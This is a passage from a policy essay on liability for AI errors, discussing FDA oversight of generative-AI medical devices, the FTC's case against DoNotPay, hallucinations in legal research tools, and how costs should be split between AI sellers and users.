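Patients may also get less protection than the rule suggests. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software, including some meant for patients. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for, so a general chatbot may not be covered even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. If the rules make specialised medical chatbots expensive or scarce, patients may use a general one instead.

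In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In its discussion paper, summarised in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges that some users might be unable to identify incorrect output. It also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice to patients any less directive. Such a disclaimer probably doesn't help much, because people readily accept fluent answers from AI.

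One idea in the paper is to evaluate these devices like doctors, who have to show their competence before they can practise. The software, rather than its user, would then have to pass the test. Patients already rely on this system when they choose a surgeon whose work they can't judge. But exams work for doctors partly because someone who answers the hard questions correctly can usually be trusted with the easy ones. AI systems are less consistent, so they would need much broader tests and monitoring after they go on sale.

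Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the proposal isn't binding and drew hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the proposal's plan to assess how independently a device acts and how much harm its errors could do, but warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

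### Holding sellers to their promises

DoNotPay, an American company, advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of misleading its customers. According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and hadn't hired any lawyers to check the quality of its legal services. The company agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming that it could replace a professional unless it had evidence. The FTC finalised the order in early 2025.

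The FTC held DoNotPay responsible for testing whether its chatbot was as good as a lawyer. A customer with a parking ticket can't find that out, but the company could have paid lawyers to grade a few hundred of the chatbot's answers. Customers who believed they had a robot lawyer also had less reason to check its work.

However, the order doesn't require the service to work well. DoNotPay can keep selling it if it advertises more modestly, much as Tesla kept selling driver assistance in California after dropping the name "Autopilot" from its marketing there.

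Promises can also mislead professionals. The two largest legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, had advertised their AI research tools as avoiding or greatly reducing invented material. The tools search a legal database before they answer. Magesh and colleagues tested them with more than 200 questions and found that 17% to 33% of the answers, depending on the tool, were false or cited sources that didn't support them. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks five questions has a 61% chance of getting at least one bad answer at the lower rate and an 86% chance at the higher.

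The researchers ran the tests in 2024 and made some of the questions deliberately difficult, so everyday error rates are probably lower now. But the results show that even when every cited case is real, as promised, the answer can still be wrong, and a user who only checks that the cases exist won't notice.

Sellers could publish their tools' error rates. The AI Act will require the instructions for high-risk systems to include the systems' accuracy. Publishing an error rate of 17% would help a novice more than a general warning that AI can make mistakes, provided the test questions resemble the novice's own.

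Legal publishers have also fixed one problem for all their users at once. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented cases to his decision in 2023, Westlaw and Lexis added its full text to their databases, with links to other invented cases, so anyone who looked it up would have found it. The publishers removed the searchable text within days, and they now put warnings on decisions that discuss invented citations. By June 2026, UNC Law Library had found only one other court decision that cited the case, in a lawyer disciplinary matter. We can't tell how many people would have relied on the case otherwise, but the repair required no work or skill from users.

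### Who should bear the cost?

Rules that make users responsible can punish people who had little chance of noticing the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crew of Flight 447.

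Green also describes a case in which Detroit police arrested the wrong man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, since they had chosen to introduce a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

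Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone who misses an error. The Detroit investigators could have done more to check the match. A fair rule would depend on whether the person had enough knowledge, time and authority to catch the problem. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing usually had all three. A restaurant owner who has never heard of access rules lacks the knowledge, yet Lovable's terms make the owner responsible for reviewing the output.

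The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For many software faults, that is the seller, who can spread the cost of expertise over many customers. In an invented example, a company sells an app builder to 100,000 customers, and a security review costs $300. If every customer pays for a review, they spend $30 million in total. If the company instead hires ten engineers at $200,000 each to build and maintain automatic checks, it spends $2 million a year, or $20 per customer. Automatic checks would miss some faults that a human reviewer would catch, but customers who don't know they need a review won't pay for one.

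Imposing duties on sellers has drawbacks too. The company will probably pass on some of the $20 to customers, and the risk of expensive lawsuits could make it withdraw the product or refuse certain customers. Those who can afford a professional can hire one instead, but the others may be left without help. This danger is real, though business groups have an interest in exaggerating it.

Competence requirements exclude people more directly. In most American states, only licensed lawyers may give legal advice, with some exceptions. In January 2023, DoNotPay's founder dropped a plan to have AI tell a defendant what to say in traffic court because, he said, state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The FTC's later allegations about the company's testing suggest that the AI might have given the defendant bad advice. But hiring a lawyer to fight a small fine rarely makes sense, so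 a ban on cheap legal advice often leaves people with no advice.

Licensing airline pilots makes sense because passengers can't protect themselves from a bad pilot and most people don't need to fly a plane. A rule that only programmers may publish apps would prevent some leaks, but it would also exclude most of the people Lovable was meant to help, including those whose apps hold nothing sensitive.

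A better rule would depend on what the app does. Someone could publish a page of recipes without review, but the app builder would have to test the access rules before the app could collect customers' phone numbers. The owner would only need to answer questions about who should see which data. For medical records or payments, the law could also require an independent expert to approve the app. Some useful apps would still cost more and a few would never get built, but customers whose data is at risk would no longer depend on the owner knowing what to check.
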